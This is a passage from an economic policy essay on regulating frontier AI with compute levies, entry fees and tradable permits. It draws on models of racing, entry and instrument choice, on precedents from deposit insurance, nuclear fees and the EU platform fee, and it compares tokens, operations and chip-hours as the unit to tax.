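Frontier developers are also large, and Spulber accepts that large entrants pay too much under a flat rate. He recommends charging them for the harm each successive unit adds. In the running example, this would lower the fourth developer's bill from 22.2 to 19.4, which is 1.7 too little because the charge leaves out the extra net benefit the other three would have produced without the fourth.

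### Customers taken from rivals

In the running example, everything a newcomer earns comes from new benefits to its users. If a newcomer also takes business from rivals, that can distort entry as well as the use of compute. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, found that when a newcomer causes existing firms to sell less, its entry is worth more to the newcomer than to society. They call this the business-stealing effect.

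Suppose 3 of the fourth developer's earnings are taken from rivals. It still earns 5.6, but it adds only 3.7 to society's net gain. If its fixed cost is 5, it joins and society is 1.3 worse off. A levy set equal to the harm from compute doesn't prevent this, since taking a customer from a rival doesn't make a chip-hour more dangerous.

*Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) confirms Mankiw and Whinston's result under more general cost conditions, but finds that too few firms enter when a newcomer increases its rivals' business. An AI company might increase its rivals' business by publishing tools they could build on. A newcomer may also benefit customers through lower prices or more variety. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* estimated the balance of such effects in 135 American cities from how listening and revenue changed with the number of stations. There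 seems to be no such estimate for frontier AI, so a government would have little basis for setting the part of a fee meant to correct for customers taken from rivals.

### Whether a new laboratory adds danger of its own

The safety case for an entry fee depends on dangers that grow with the number of developers rather than the amount of compute. One such danger may be the theft of a model's weights, the parameters that let anyone with enough chips run the model. If each developer has a 2 percent chance a year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one developer losing them is 7.8 percent with four developers and 14.9 percent with eight. But a second theft may do less harm than the first, and a lagging developer's weights are less dangerous than the leader's. Each added developer also creates another place where an accident can start, because it has its own staff and procedures.

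Concentrating compute also has dangers. If two developers merged, there would be one set of weights to guard instead of two, but the merged company could train a more capable model than either could alone. If that made compute more dangerous in larger blocks, Carlton and Loury's formula would call for a rebate. For example, if the harm from each developer didn't depend on the others and grew with the square of its own compute, half of that compute should be tax-free.

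Gan doesn't estimate how one more laboratory changes the physical risk. The table compares racing results from two versions of the model. In the main version, the industry's hazard at a given pace is the same however many developers there are. In the alternative, each developer contributes a third of the hazard of a three-developer industry. The alternative's figures come from Gan's equations.

| Developers | Industry hazard fixed: research share | Industry hazard fixed: probability of catastrophe | Hazard fixed per developer: research share | Hazard fixed per developer: probability of catastrophe |
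|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 34% | 87% |

If the industry's hazard is fixed, a fifth developer makes no difference because the others are already putting everything but the 5 percent for safety into research. If the hazard is fixed per developer, each developer always bears the same share of the danger it creates. Beyond three developers, each one's chance of winning the leadership prize also shrinks, so it gains less from speeding up. Research therefore slows, but the extra hazard outweighs the slowdown.

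The two assumptions affect a fee very differently. Each newcomer in Gan's model brings its own chips. If it still adds no danger at a given pace, it would get back its entire levy under Carlton and Loury's formula, apart from any charge for making others race. It is hard to believe that a real laboratory would add no danger at a given pace, and Gan assumes this only to isolate the effect of competition.

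A fourth developer adds a third to the industry's compute as well as to its hazard, so the alternative doesn't prove that an entry fee is necessary. The need for a fee depends on how much of the added hazard a levy would charge for. In Gan's calibration, the first units of research compute add more hazard than later ones, so a rate based on the last unit covers only about a third of the hazard a developer brings, both in a race and at the coordinated pace. An entry fee would have to cover the other two thirds. At the coordinated pace, a fourth developer raises the probability of catastrophe from 5.8 to 7.7 percent. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $19 billion, and the fee would be roughly $12 billion over the 69 months of the takeoff period. This figure depends on all the guesswork in the model, but it shows that the fee could be larger than the levy.

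### The same resources in more hands

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to addressing what happens when more developers share the same compute. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the danger rises.

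If this is right, the harm depends on the number of developers even when total compute stays the same, so a charge on total compute can't be enough. The charge is also the same whether a chip-hour is spent on safety or speed. But the result comes from a theoretical model in which being first is very valuable, not from data on how real companies divide their chips.

The model also has a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from reaching AGI. With more firms than that, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway. According to Dziuda, as UChicago Harris (2026) reports, a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. In Case A, by contrast, a company avoids the loss by staying out.

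When firms have fewer resources, AGI always arrives later, but whether it is safer depends on whether the number of developers is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris says that giving firms more resources may improve safety when there are few of them, because they can spend more on both safety and capability. A levy that leaves a handful of developers with fewer chips could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of a compute levy with open entry.

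Free entry doesn't correct the problem by itself either. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, where companies lose customers as AI replaces workers, companies also enter until profits no longer cover the cost of entry. Suppose that companies share $12 million of profit equally, that each prefers to automate only if there are at least three of them, and that universal automation costs each one $2 million. If entry costs $1 million, four companies enter and all automate, so each earns $1 million before the entry cost instead of the $3 million it would have earned if none had automated. If entry costs $3 million, only two enter, and they earn $6 million each without automating. A third stays out because all three would then automate, leaving it with $2 million, which is less than the cost of entry.

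In the second case, the prospect of a damaging race keeps newcomers out, and the two existing companies keep high profits. This depends on automation being all or nothing. When each further task is harder to automate than the last, that barrier disappears. In the paper's numerical tests of this version, enough companies entered to set off automation in more than 94 percent of cases.

### Setting an entry fee

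In the running example, the right fee for a newcomer has three parts:

entry fee = danger from its presence + business taken from rivals − excess levy it pays

Suppose that a frontier developer again costs society 6 a year apart from its compute, but that only half of this is its own fixed cost and the other half is the danger its presence poses to the public. The best number of developers is still four. A company deciding whether to join considers only its own fixed cost of 3, so six join under the full marginal levy, and the net gain is 39 instead of 42.7. If newcomers take no business from rivals, the right fee is 3 minus the excess levy of 1.1, which is 1.9, or about $190 million a year. With this fee, only four developers can join profitably.

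This fee doesn't have to be exact, because any amount between 1.1 and 2.6 results in four developers. A fee of 3, equal to the full danger from a developer's presence, would drive out the fourth.

A government could also raise the levy to keep out surplus developers. A rate 3 percent above the marginal harm is enough to keep out the sixth developer, and one 25 percent above it also keeps out the fifth. The net gain is about 41.4 in both cases, and no rate can push it above 41.5 because a higher rate also makes the remaining developers use too little compute. Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas (1994), in *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure*, found that when entry is free, the best pollution tax on an industry with a few large firms can likewise be higher than the marginal harm, but a licence fee with a tax below the marginal harm can do better still. The tax can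 be that low because firms with little competition already limit their output.

Small errors in the rate can have large effects when there are only a few developers. In the earlier case, where the whole fixed cost of 6 was the developer's own, a levy 6 percent below the marginal harm would let in the fourth developer, and total compute would jump by about 12 percent. *Environmental Policy When Market Structure and Plant Locations are Endogenous* finds similar jumps in a model of two polluting firms and two regions, where a slightly stricter policy can make a firm close a plant or move production abroad. A developer that moved abroad to avoid a levy could still endanger the country it left.

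Open entry also changes what a government can safely do with the revenue, because a fixed refund to developers acts as a negative entry fee. If each developer in the running example received an equal share of the revenue from the full marginal levy, 30 companies would find it worthwhile to pay the fixed cost of 6, when the best number is four. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a universal basic income would have a similar side effect, since it would raise companies' sales and so attract more companies. Giving the money to the public or spending it on safety work is safer than refunding it to developers.

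Limiting each developer's compute instead of charging for it has the same drawback. If a government in the running example capped every developer at 3.33 units without a levy, each would earn 27.8 instead of 5.6, and newcomers would keep entering. Spulber shows that, in general, setting the same limit for every firm attracts too many firms and leaves total pollution too high, because each firm gets a free right to pollute.

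### Whether entry fees protect incumbents

Critics who call Amodei's proposed rules regulatory capture would have an even stronger case against an entry fee, which costs a start-up as much as a giant. Existing developers gain from the fee in the running example. Under the levy alone, six developers each make a profit of about 0.1 after fixed costs. With a fee of 1.9, four developers each make 0.7, even after paying the fee. Politicians may also like the result. Schoonbeek and de Vries (2008) looked for conditions under which an environmental tax that reduces competition suits both the government and the established firm. A government therefore can't assume that a fee is harmless just because the companies that pay it don't object.

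A one-off fee charged only to newcomers would benefit existing developers. An annual fee on every developer treats them all equally, and a government can set it near the top of the range that gives the right number of developers. At a fee of 2.5, each of the four developers keeps less than 0.1. Auctioning four yearly licences would have much the same effect, and the government would not need to know what developers earn, but it would still have to decide how many licences to sell.

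Timing is harder to deal with, because a developer pays a levy as it uses compute but may owe a fee before it has any customers. A company with large reserves can wait longer for them. In the running example, the fee is less than a tenth of the levy bill, so it probably wouldn't decide who can afford to compete. If Gan's calibration is closer to the truth and the fee is about twice the levy bill, it easily could.

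A flat fee could also keep out the wrong companies. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a cautious public developer can make the race safer, partly because its private rivals become more careful. A discount for developers that can show an inspector their weights are well protected would make it easier for careful newcomers to enter. It would also bring the fee closer to the charge on danger itself that Spulber recommends, and give existing developers a reason to improve their security, which neither a flat fee nor a levy on chip-hours does.

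## Resetting the charge as developers come and go

So far in the running example, the right rate has changed whenever the number of developers did. But rates written into law often stay the same. Congress set the federal petrol tax at 18.4 cents a gallon in 1993 and had not changed it three decades later. If a compute levy stayed fixed for even a few years, the industry paying it could change a lot in that time.

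### A frozen rate and a frozen cap

In Case A, where the developers share the whole loss equally, the right rate for two developers is 2.5, or 25 cents a chip-hour. Each then uses 5 units of compute. If the government keeps that rate as more developers join, each newcomer also uses 5 units, so total use is 10 units with two developers, 20 with four and 40 with eight.

The government could instead fix the total by issuing permits for 10 units and letting developers trade them. Newcomers would then have to buy permits from other developers. The table compares the two policies using the running example's formulas.

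| Case A | 2 developers | 4 developers | 8 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy frozen at 2.5: total compute | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Levy frozen at 2.5: net gain | 50 | 50 | −100 |
| Cap frozen at 10: permit price | 2.5 | 6.25 | 8.1 |
| Cap frozen at 10: net gain | 50 | 62.5 | 69 |
| Best possible net gain | 50 | 66.7 | 80 |

With eight developers, the best total is 16 units. The cap is 6 units too low, and the levy lets through 24 units too many. Since the loss grows with the square of the error, the levy's error causes 16 times as much loss as the cap's.

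The permit prices are based on the assumption that a developer buying a permit still counts its share of the harm from using it. If it realises that a rival would otherwise use the permit and do the same harm, it will pay more, up to 7.5 with four developers and 8.75 with eight. The total stays at 10 either way.

The cap loses its advantage when developers leave. Suppose the government sets the right policy for four developers, a levy of 5 or a cap of 13.3, and two of them drop out. The levy is now too high and cuts the total to 6.7, below the best total of 10. The cap no longer restrains anyone, because two developers would use 13.3 without any policy. The net gain is 44.4 under either policy.

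### Prices against quantities

Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when a regulator that can't keep adjusting should fix a price and when it should fix a quantity. The regulator has to choose before it knows how much companies gain from the activity. If it sets a price and companies turn out to gain more than it thought, they do too much. If it sets a quantity, they can't do more even when more would be worthwhile. For small errors, the comparison comes down to

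advantage of a levy over a cap = σ² × (b − h) / (2 × b²)

Here b is how fast the value of the next unit falls as the total rises, h is how fast its harm rises, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the value. A levy is better than a cap when b is larger than h, and worse when b is smaller.

In Case B, where outsiders bear all the harm, each unit of compute added to the total by n developers lowers the value of the next unit by 1/n and raises its harm by 1/2. The levy and the cap therefore do equally well with two developers, and the cap does better with more than two. Every developer reacts to a levy set at the wrong rate, so the error in total compute grows with the number of developers. In Case A, the levy and the cap do equally well with four developers, because each developer bears some of the harm and so reacts less to the wrong rate.

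Growth in demand has the same effect as an error about value. Suppose the government sets the right rate or cap for Case A, and the value of each developer's first unit of compute then rises from 10 to 20.

| Net gain after demand grows, Case A | 2 developers | 4 developers | 8 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy left unchanged | 194 | 200 | −116 |
| Cap left unchanged | 150 | 200 | 240 |
| Best possible | 200 | 267 | 320 |

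With two developers, the levy does better because it lets compute expand when compute becomes more useful, but with eight developers, compute expands far too much.

Demand for AI compute is growing very fast. In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, so after 18 months a cap frozen at the starting level would leave developers with an eighth of the compute they would otherwise have. A government is unlikely to hold such a cap for long. It could let the cap grow along a planned path, but if it misjudged the growth, the cap would be either useless or very expensive.

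Gan studies a rule that sets aside a fixed share of compute for safety research, so the amount adjusts automatically as total compute changes. If total compute doubles in six months, a 5 percent share provides twice as much safety compute. Gan also finds that a developer loses little by committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the safety work also advances capability. The model has only one developer, so it doesn't show whether a constant share would still work if new developers entered.

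The case for a cap is stronger when harm jumps at a threshold, but only if the government knows roughly where the threshold is. Suppose four developers cause no harm as long as they use no more than 20 units in total, but exceeding 20 causes an accident that costs outsiders 100, or $10 billion. The government thinks a developer's first unit is equally likely to be worth 9 or 11.

A cap at 20 prevents the accident and gives an average net gain of 150. A levy of 5 gives the same total on average, but developers use either 16 or 24 units, so there is an accident half the time and the average gain is 102. Raising the levy to 6 prevents the accident in both cases, but it also cuts the total to 12 units when demand is low, and the average gain is 130.

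Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 10 and 50 units with equal probability. Each further unit in that range then has a one in 40 chance of setting off the accident, so its expected harm is 2.5 whatever the total. A levy of 2.5 is therefore right at either level of demand. But it beats the best cap by only 2, whereas the cautious levy did worse than the cap by 20 when the threshold was known. A government that has some idea where the danger starts therefore risks less with a cap.

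Two later papers refine Weitzman's test. Robert Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, found that a quantity limit becomes more attractive if the activity tends to be most harmful when companies value it most. That seems likely for AI, since a breakthrough that makes compute more profitable could also make models more dangerous. Richard Newell and William Pizer (2003), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, studied pollution that builds up over many years. One year's emissions hardly change the total, so the harm from the next tonne is almost the same however much companies emit that year, which favours a price.

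Newell and Pizer's argument applies to the safety stock over short periods, because a busy month barely changes what an evaluation team is worth. The argument applies less well over several years of fast growth. A reasonable compromise would be to set a price for each period and adjust it between periods as the stock changes.

### A rate that follows the stock

A regulator that can measure the stock doesn't have to freeze anything. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the general argument in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002) that a tax whose rate rises with the marginal harm works better than a fixed quantity, even when the regulator doesn't know what companies gain.

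The regulator could measure capacity by counting qualified evaluation teams and recording how long developers wait for a test. Knowledge is harder to measure. One option is to plant known faults in new models and see what share the evaluators find. If that share falls from one generation of models to the next, their methods are probably going out of date.

The earlier shadow-value example gives a simple formula for capacity. With 40 teams, a chip-hour costs society 10 cents, and the cost is inversely proportional to the number of teams:

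rate = 10 cents × 40 / number of teams

With 30 teams, the rate is 13.3 cents. If developers bear part of the loss, the regulator multiplies the result by the uncounted share, 1 − q/n, so it must also track the number of developers.

The stock responds slowly to new developers, though, taking years to fall from 40 teams to 30 in that example. One year after they arrive, there are still 38.6 teams, so the formula gives 10.4 cents. But the right rate is already 11.3 cents on the day the developers arrive, because a team lost now will still be missing later, when teams are scarcer. The regulator would do better to include total compute in the formula too, since compute jumps as soon as newcomers start work.

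Collecting the figures also takes time. Suppose the regulator measures compute use from January to March, checks the data in the spring and applies the new rate from July to September. If compute use doubles every six months, developers will be using twice as much by then as the rate assumes.

Resetting too sharply can do more damage than resetting late. Suppose each year the government charges Case A's developers the rate that last year's total compute implies. With two developers, the total settles close to the right level within a few years. If the number rises to four while the rate for two is in force, the total keeps swinging between 20 and 6.7 units. If the number rises to eight while the rate for four is in force, the total alternates between zero and 53.3 units.

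Real developers order chips well in advance and would anticipate the next rate, so their compute use wouldn't swing this far. The regulator can also damp the swings by moving only part of the way to the newly calculated rate at each reset. With eight developers paying the old rate of 5, last year's compute implies a new rate of 11.7. Moving 30 percent of the way gives 7, which is the correct rate. The regulator wouldn't know to pick 30 percent, but in this example the rate eventually settles with any adjustment below 60 percent. The regulator could also charge a provisional rate during the year and send a final bill based on how much compute everyone used.

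Large developers complicate this, because each knows its own compute moves the rate. If the rate adjusts within the year, each developer uses less compute to keep its bill down, as it would under an average levy. In Case A, total compute is 8.9 units instead of 10 with two developers, and 14.7 instead of 16 with eight. The government can correct this by charging only n/(n + 1) of the rate that the harm implies, which is two thirds with two developers and eight ninths with eight.

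Hassan Benchekroun and Ngo Van Long studied the same problem over time in *Efficiency Inducing Taxation for Polluting Oligopolists* (1998). In their model, a few large firms add to a stock of pollution, and each knows that producing more now will raise its tax later. They showed that a tax rate that depends only on the current stock can still lead the firms to produce the best amount at every date. The right rate may be negative while the stock is small, because the prospect of higher taxes already makes the firms hold back. The model assumes a fixed number of firms, so a government would need to recalculate the rule when a new firm enters.

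A developer in a race might instead use its influence on the rate to hurt its rivals. With four developers in Case A, one that uses an extra unit raises everyone's rate by 0.375, which costs its three rivals a total of 3.75, or $375 million a year. A rich company might decide that this justifies its own extra expense. Developers could also game the measurement, for example by delaying a large training run until after the count or by lending evaluators back to the public pool just before it. Averaging over the whole year instead of counting on one day would make this harder, but it would not stop a company from actually using more compute to hurt its rivals.

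### When the payers of other levies changed

No government has run a stock-indexed compute levy, but several have run charges on an industry while companies joined or left it.

American deposit insurance comes closest to a levy tied to a stock. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays customers when a bank fails, using a fund that banks pay into. Under a 1996 law, the FDIC could not charge healthy, well-run banks while the fund held at least $1.25 for every $100 of insured deposits. More than nine in ten banks therefore paid nothing for most of the following decade, and hundreds of new banks joined without having paid into the fund. Merrill Lynch and Salomon Smith Barney also paid nothing when they moved tens of billions of dollars from customers' brokerage accounts into insured accounts at affiliated banks.

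This diluted the fund. If newcomers increase total deposits by 10 percent but pay nothing into the fund, a fund holding $1.25 per $100 of deposits drops to $1.14, even if no bank fails. The main bank fund fell from $1.35 to $1.26 per $100 during 2001, partly for this reason. If the ratio had stayed below $1.25 for long, the law would have required all banks to pay steep premiums, including those that had built up the fund.

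Congress changed the system with the Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005, which became law in February 2006. The FDIC could now charge every bank according to its risk, even when the fund was full. Banks that had paid in before 1997 got credits worth about $4.7 billion towards future premiums. From 2007, the safest banks paid 5 to 7 cents a year per $100 of deposits. The change came too late to build much of a reserve before the financial crisis, and by the end of 2009 the fund was $20.9 billion in deficit.

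The FDIC's old rule failed because it charged banks nothing for adding claims on the fund whenever the fund looked full. A compute levy that dropped to zero once there were "enough" evaluators would have the same fault. The comparison applies only to capacity, because developers can share knowledge without diluting it. Trained evaluators are also harder to replace than money. The FDIC collected about $45 billion at the end of 2009 by making banks pay three years of premiums in advance, but trained evaluators can't be collected that way.

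The American nuclear industry had the opposite problem, because its payers were leaving. Since 1991, Congress has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget from the companies it licenses, and much of this comes from a yearly fee on each operating reactor. The number of reactors fell from 104 at the start of 2013 to 92 at the end of 2022. Split equally, a fixed bill of $450 million would have risen from $4.3 million to $4.9 million per reactor. A higher fee also makes a struggling reactor slightly more likely to close, and each closure raises the fee for the rest.

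Congress responded in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, signed in January 2019. From the 2021 budget year, the yearly fee per reactor may not normally exceed its 2015 level of about $4.8 million, adjusted for inflation. If more reactors close, the commission has to spend less or taxpayers have to pay more. For AI, such a cap would protect the remaining developers from a rising cost-recovery bill, but it would not make the charge match the harm more closely. The fee is charged per reactor, not per unit of electricity, so it works more like an entry fee than a compute levy. In 2016, the commission adopted a sliding scale that charges small reactors less than large ones.

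Reactors open and close over years, and their locations are well known. AI developers can come and go much faster, so the European Union's fee on large online platforms is a useful comparison. The Digital Services Act makes services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for their own supervision. The European Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023 and has added others since. The fees totalled about €45 million in the first year and about €58 million in the second.

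The Commission divides the bill mainly by number of users, but no company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit. A company that makes no profit pays nothing, and the others cover its share. Under a similar limit, an AI developer that spent heavily on chips and reported a loss would owe nothing, however much compute it used.

Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set their first bills. The court ruled that the Commission should have adopted its method for counting users in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and member states can block, rather than in the individual fee decisions. It left the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct this.

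The ruling was about procedure and did not reject the idea of the fee. It matters a good deal for an indexed levy because the rate would depend on counts of compute, developers and evaluators. A legislature would need to specify in advance who decides how to count them. Otherwise, a developer could have its charge overturned without disputing that compute does harm.

### Trading permits for AI compute

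Several writers in 2026 proposed permits, which fix the amount of compute and let the price vary. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* suggests capping the total compute for "high-stakes" training runs in each period. Developers would trade permits measured in units of compute. The government could auction these permits and spend the revenue on audits and testing in countries that lack them.

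In Christoph's scheme, independent evaluators also judge how risky each developer is, and a safer developer needs fewer permits for the same run. A developer that lowers its risk multiplier from 1 to 0.5 can use twice as much compute with the same permits. This rewards careful developers, which a plain levy on chip-hours does not, but the cap no longer fixes the total amount of compute. If every developer's multiplier fell from 1 to 0.5, a cap of 10 would allow 20 units of compute, and the public would be relying on the evaluators' judgment that each unit had become half as dangerous.

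Christoph takes the European carbon market, which opened in 2005, as a model. Regulators issued too many permits at first, and prices crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent. Christoph accepts that developers might split a large run into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, and that it would be hard to decide which runs count as high-stakes.

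Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want permits for deployment compute only, mainly to save energy and help smaller companies compete. They worry that a cap on training would harm research. The government would hand out the permits free, so that companies don't move abroad to avoid paying for them, using the formula

permits = company's output × efficiency benchmark × assistance factor

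Output is the company's own computation, and the benchmark is the power allowed for each operation. Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computation and the benchmark is 0.9. Each gets 90 permits. If one needs 100 and the other only 80, the second can sell its 10 spare permits to the first. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the government can lower it to punish a company, for example for breaking the rules or monopolistic conduct.

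But if a third company of the same size joins, the government issues another 90 permits, so the total number of permits grows with the industry. The scheme controls the power used per operation much more than the amount of compute. Bornstein and Bedi prove that each company uses less compute than it would without the scheme, but their proof takes the permit price as given. With their formula and illustrative costs, a company that would have used 10 units of compute uses 7.1. At the same permit price, twice as many companies use twice as much compute, as they would under a frozen levy.

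AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has the largest scheme of the three. The scenario recommends how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040, and the group presents it as a plan, not a prediction. In a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, the countries involved limit robot and compute production to fourfold growth a year. By 2032, the American cap is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

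A limit of fourfold growth a year lets compute double every six months, which is how fast it grows in Gan's scenario without any cap. The limit therefore matters only if AI speeds up the building of chips and robots, as the plan expects. A cap that rises each year is much easier for an industry to accept than a fixed one, but it could still let the safety stock fall a long way.

Governments would auction these permits and pay the proceeds to the public as a dividend, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Unlike a refund to developers, a dividend wouldn't encourage more developers to enter the market. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that, under the plan, if production of consumer hardware headed for about twice its current level, governments might need to cap that too or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that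 nobody can train AI on them.

A cap is harder to divide between countries than between companies. *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that there is no obvious split between the United States and China. China has more people and is ahead in robots, so it would lose some of its lead under a limit per person, while the United States would object to a split based on what each country already has. A levy avoids this negotiation because countries can agree on a rate without agreeing on how much compute each may use. However, they then have to trust each other to collect the levy.

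### Whether a few holders could corner the market

Who holds the permits at the start matters a great deal to a newcomer. Suppose the two developers in Case B each receive 5 permits free, and two more developers then arrive. The permit price rises to 7.5, and each newcomer buys 2.5 permits from its established competitors for 18.75, or about $1.9 billion a year. In an auction, all four developers would pay the same amount to the government.

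The existing developers may also refuse to sell. By selling 2.5 permits, each would earn 18.75 and give up compute worth 15.6 to it, for a gain of 3.1, or $310 million a year. A developer will keep its permits if keeping a rival out of the market is worth more to it than that. The sum is small for a company that hopes to win the race to the most capable AI, so this objection to permits seems serious.

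*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) showed that a dominant company can distort a permit market even if it isn't trying to exclude anyone. If it starts with more permits than it needs, it sells too few in order to keep the price high. If it starts with too few, it buys fewer than it should in order to keep the price low. The market works well only if the company happens to start with the number it would have ended up with anyway, which the government can't know in advance.

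Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused permits for later years. This helps a company with uneven demand, but it also lets a rich one hoard them. Permits that expire each year would make hoarding more expensive. The government can also set some permits aside for newcomers, as the EU did from 2013 to 2020 with 5 percent of its carbon permits. But in the running example, 5 percent of the cap would be half a unit, a fifth of what a single newcomer wants when there are four developers.

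Limits on how much one company may hold are also awkward in such a small industry. California doesn't let a company that needs carbon permits buy more than 25 percent of those on sale at an auction. With three AI developers, a limit of 25 percent would leave a quarter of the permits unsold. A limit of 40 percent would allow every permit to be sold, but two developers could then hold 80 percent of them.

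Under a levy, a newcomer can always buy more compute by paying the rate, and no rival can block it by refusing to sell permits. A government that prefers a cap for safety reasons could keep some of this protection by selling extra permits to anyone at a high fixed price. Hoarding permits would then no longer keep out a well-funded rival. Total compute could exceed the cap, but only if someone was willing to pay that price.

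## Which compute to charge for

A levy and a permit scheme both need a unit to count. The running example treats every chip-hour as equally harmful. But training a stronger model probably depletes the safety stock more per chip-hour than answering a customer's email does, and safety research adds to the stock.

Suppose capability research does 16 cents of harm per chip-hour, serving customers does 4 cents, and safety research does 10 cents of good. With Gan's split of 50, 45 and 5 percent between these uses, the average harm is 9.3 cents. A uniform levy of 9.3 cents is too low for capability research, more than twice the harm from serving customers, and a penalty on safety research. It also gives a developer no reason to move chips between uses, because it adds the same amount to the cost of each. It can only reduce total compute use, and that may take years because, according to Gan, Anthropic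 buys most of its compute through multi-year commitments, well before it uses the chips.

Separate rates for each use could change the split much sooner, but only if the government can tell the uses apart.

### What each base measures

Training operations come closest to tracking how capable a model is, which is why some laws use them to decide which models to regulate. An inspector can calculate them in two ways and compare the results. The first uses the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, and the second multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. In the training run described at the start, 10,000 chips worked for 1,000 hours and did 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer declared only 2 × 10²⁵, the inspector could ask how the chips were used for the remaining 440 hours or so.

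A count of training operations leaves out the capability a model gains from working longer on each answer. It may also leave out failed runs and small experiments, unless the law includes them. But Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on every kind of training could discourage smaller companies from adapting a general model to their needs, even where an adapted version would work better.

The number of deployment operations rises with how much people use a model, and so with the opportunities to misuse it. It includes a developer's internal use, such as having a model write code for its successor. But the harm per operation varies greatly, since a person planning an attack may need fewer operations than a student revising for exams. Data-centre records can usually show whether compute was used for deployment or training, although some training now looks like deployment. In reinforcement learning,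 for example, a model produces many answers, and the training software adjusts the model based on their quality.

Tokens sold are easier to count, because developers already bill customers for them. But a levy on them would leave out training, internal use and free users. Gan reports that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025, and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. A levy on sales would therefore have missed at least 73 percent of the spending in that half-year, including the work that makes models more capable.

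A levy on chips or electricity would apply to every use of compute. A government can count the chips in a data centre or read its electricity meter, but it can't tell from either whether the chips were training a model, serving customers or doing safety research.

Changes in technology and location also affect these bases differently. The table shows how these changes affect a developer's bill if the levy applies in only one country at a fixed rate per unit. The developer's models stay equally capable, and its customers receive the same number of tokens except in the last column.

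| Base | Algorithms need half the operations | Chips do twice as much per hour and per watt | Data centres move abroad | Developer keeps the model for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Halves | No change | Falls to zero | No change |
| Deployment operations | Halves | No change | Falls to zero | Covers internal use only |
| Tokens sold | No change | No change | No change | Falls to zero |
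| Chip-hours or power | Halves | Halves | Falls to zero | Covers training and internal use |

Better algorithms are the hardest problem for a levy on operations, because they lower the bill without making the model safer. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, the rate per operation would have to double every year to keep the charge the same for a model of a given capability. A regulator could estimate the efficiency gain by recording how many operations developers need to reach a fixed score on a test.

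The levy also gives developers a reason to look for algorithms that need less compute. This is welcome if the aim is to save electricity, but it could make AI less safe, because an efficient method that leaks or is published lets many more companies train a dangerous model.

### Tokens or operations

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use the same efficiency problem to argue for taxing tokens instead of operations. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and the model's developer then finds a way to do this with half the operations. The code replaces as much human work as before, and a tax on tokens would still raise the same amount, but a tax on operations would raise only half as much.

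These token taxes are meant to make up for economic losses, such as lower wages and falling revenue from taxes on work, not to prevent catastrophes. They would be charged as a percentage of the price of tokens. They would apply only to use by final consumers, so a chatbot that one business supplies to another would be exempt. Companies with revenue below a set threshold would pay nothing.

The efficiency argument works only if the tax per token is fixed. Under a percentage tax, the tax per token would halve if competition forced the developer to pass on its savings and halve its price. A fixed tax would avoid this, but tokens are not a standard unit. Two models may divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also depends on the language. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest different rates for different families of models.

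Irwin and colleagues also describe how a developer could cheat by reporting that the same text was split into fewer tokens, secretly using a cheaper model, or hiding the tokens that a model produces while reasoning. They propose that cloud companies keep independent counts. If those counts proved unreliable, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produces its answers. Irwin and colleagues accept that only this last method would work today, because the other two are unsolved research problems.

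Companies that run open models on their own chips could avoid a token tax, since they don't buy tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips to find these companies, so even a token tax would need some of the same monitoring as a tax on operations. They concede that operations may be easier to audit and are open to combining the two taxes.

For catastrophic risk, the efficiency argument is partly right. Halving the operations behind each answer doesn't make the answer harder to misuse, so a fixed charge per token would track that danger better than a charge per operation. But a token tax doesn't reach a model that its developer trains and uses only internally. Exempting business customers also makes less sense for a safety levy than for a consumption tax, because a model that helps run a laboratory may well be more dangerous than one that plans holidays. Tokens seem a poor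 main base for a safety levy, though they could supplement a charge on training.

### Thresholds, split companies and moves abroad

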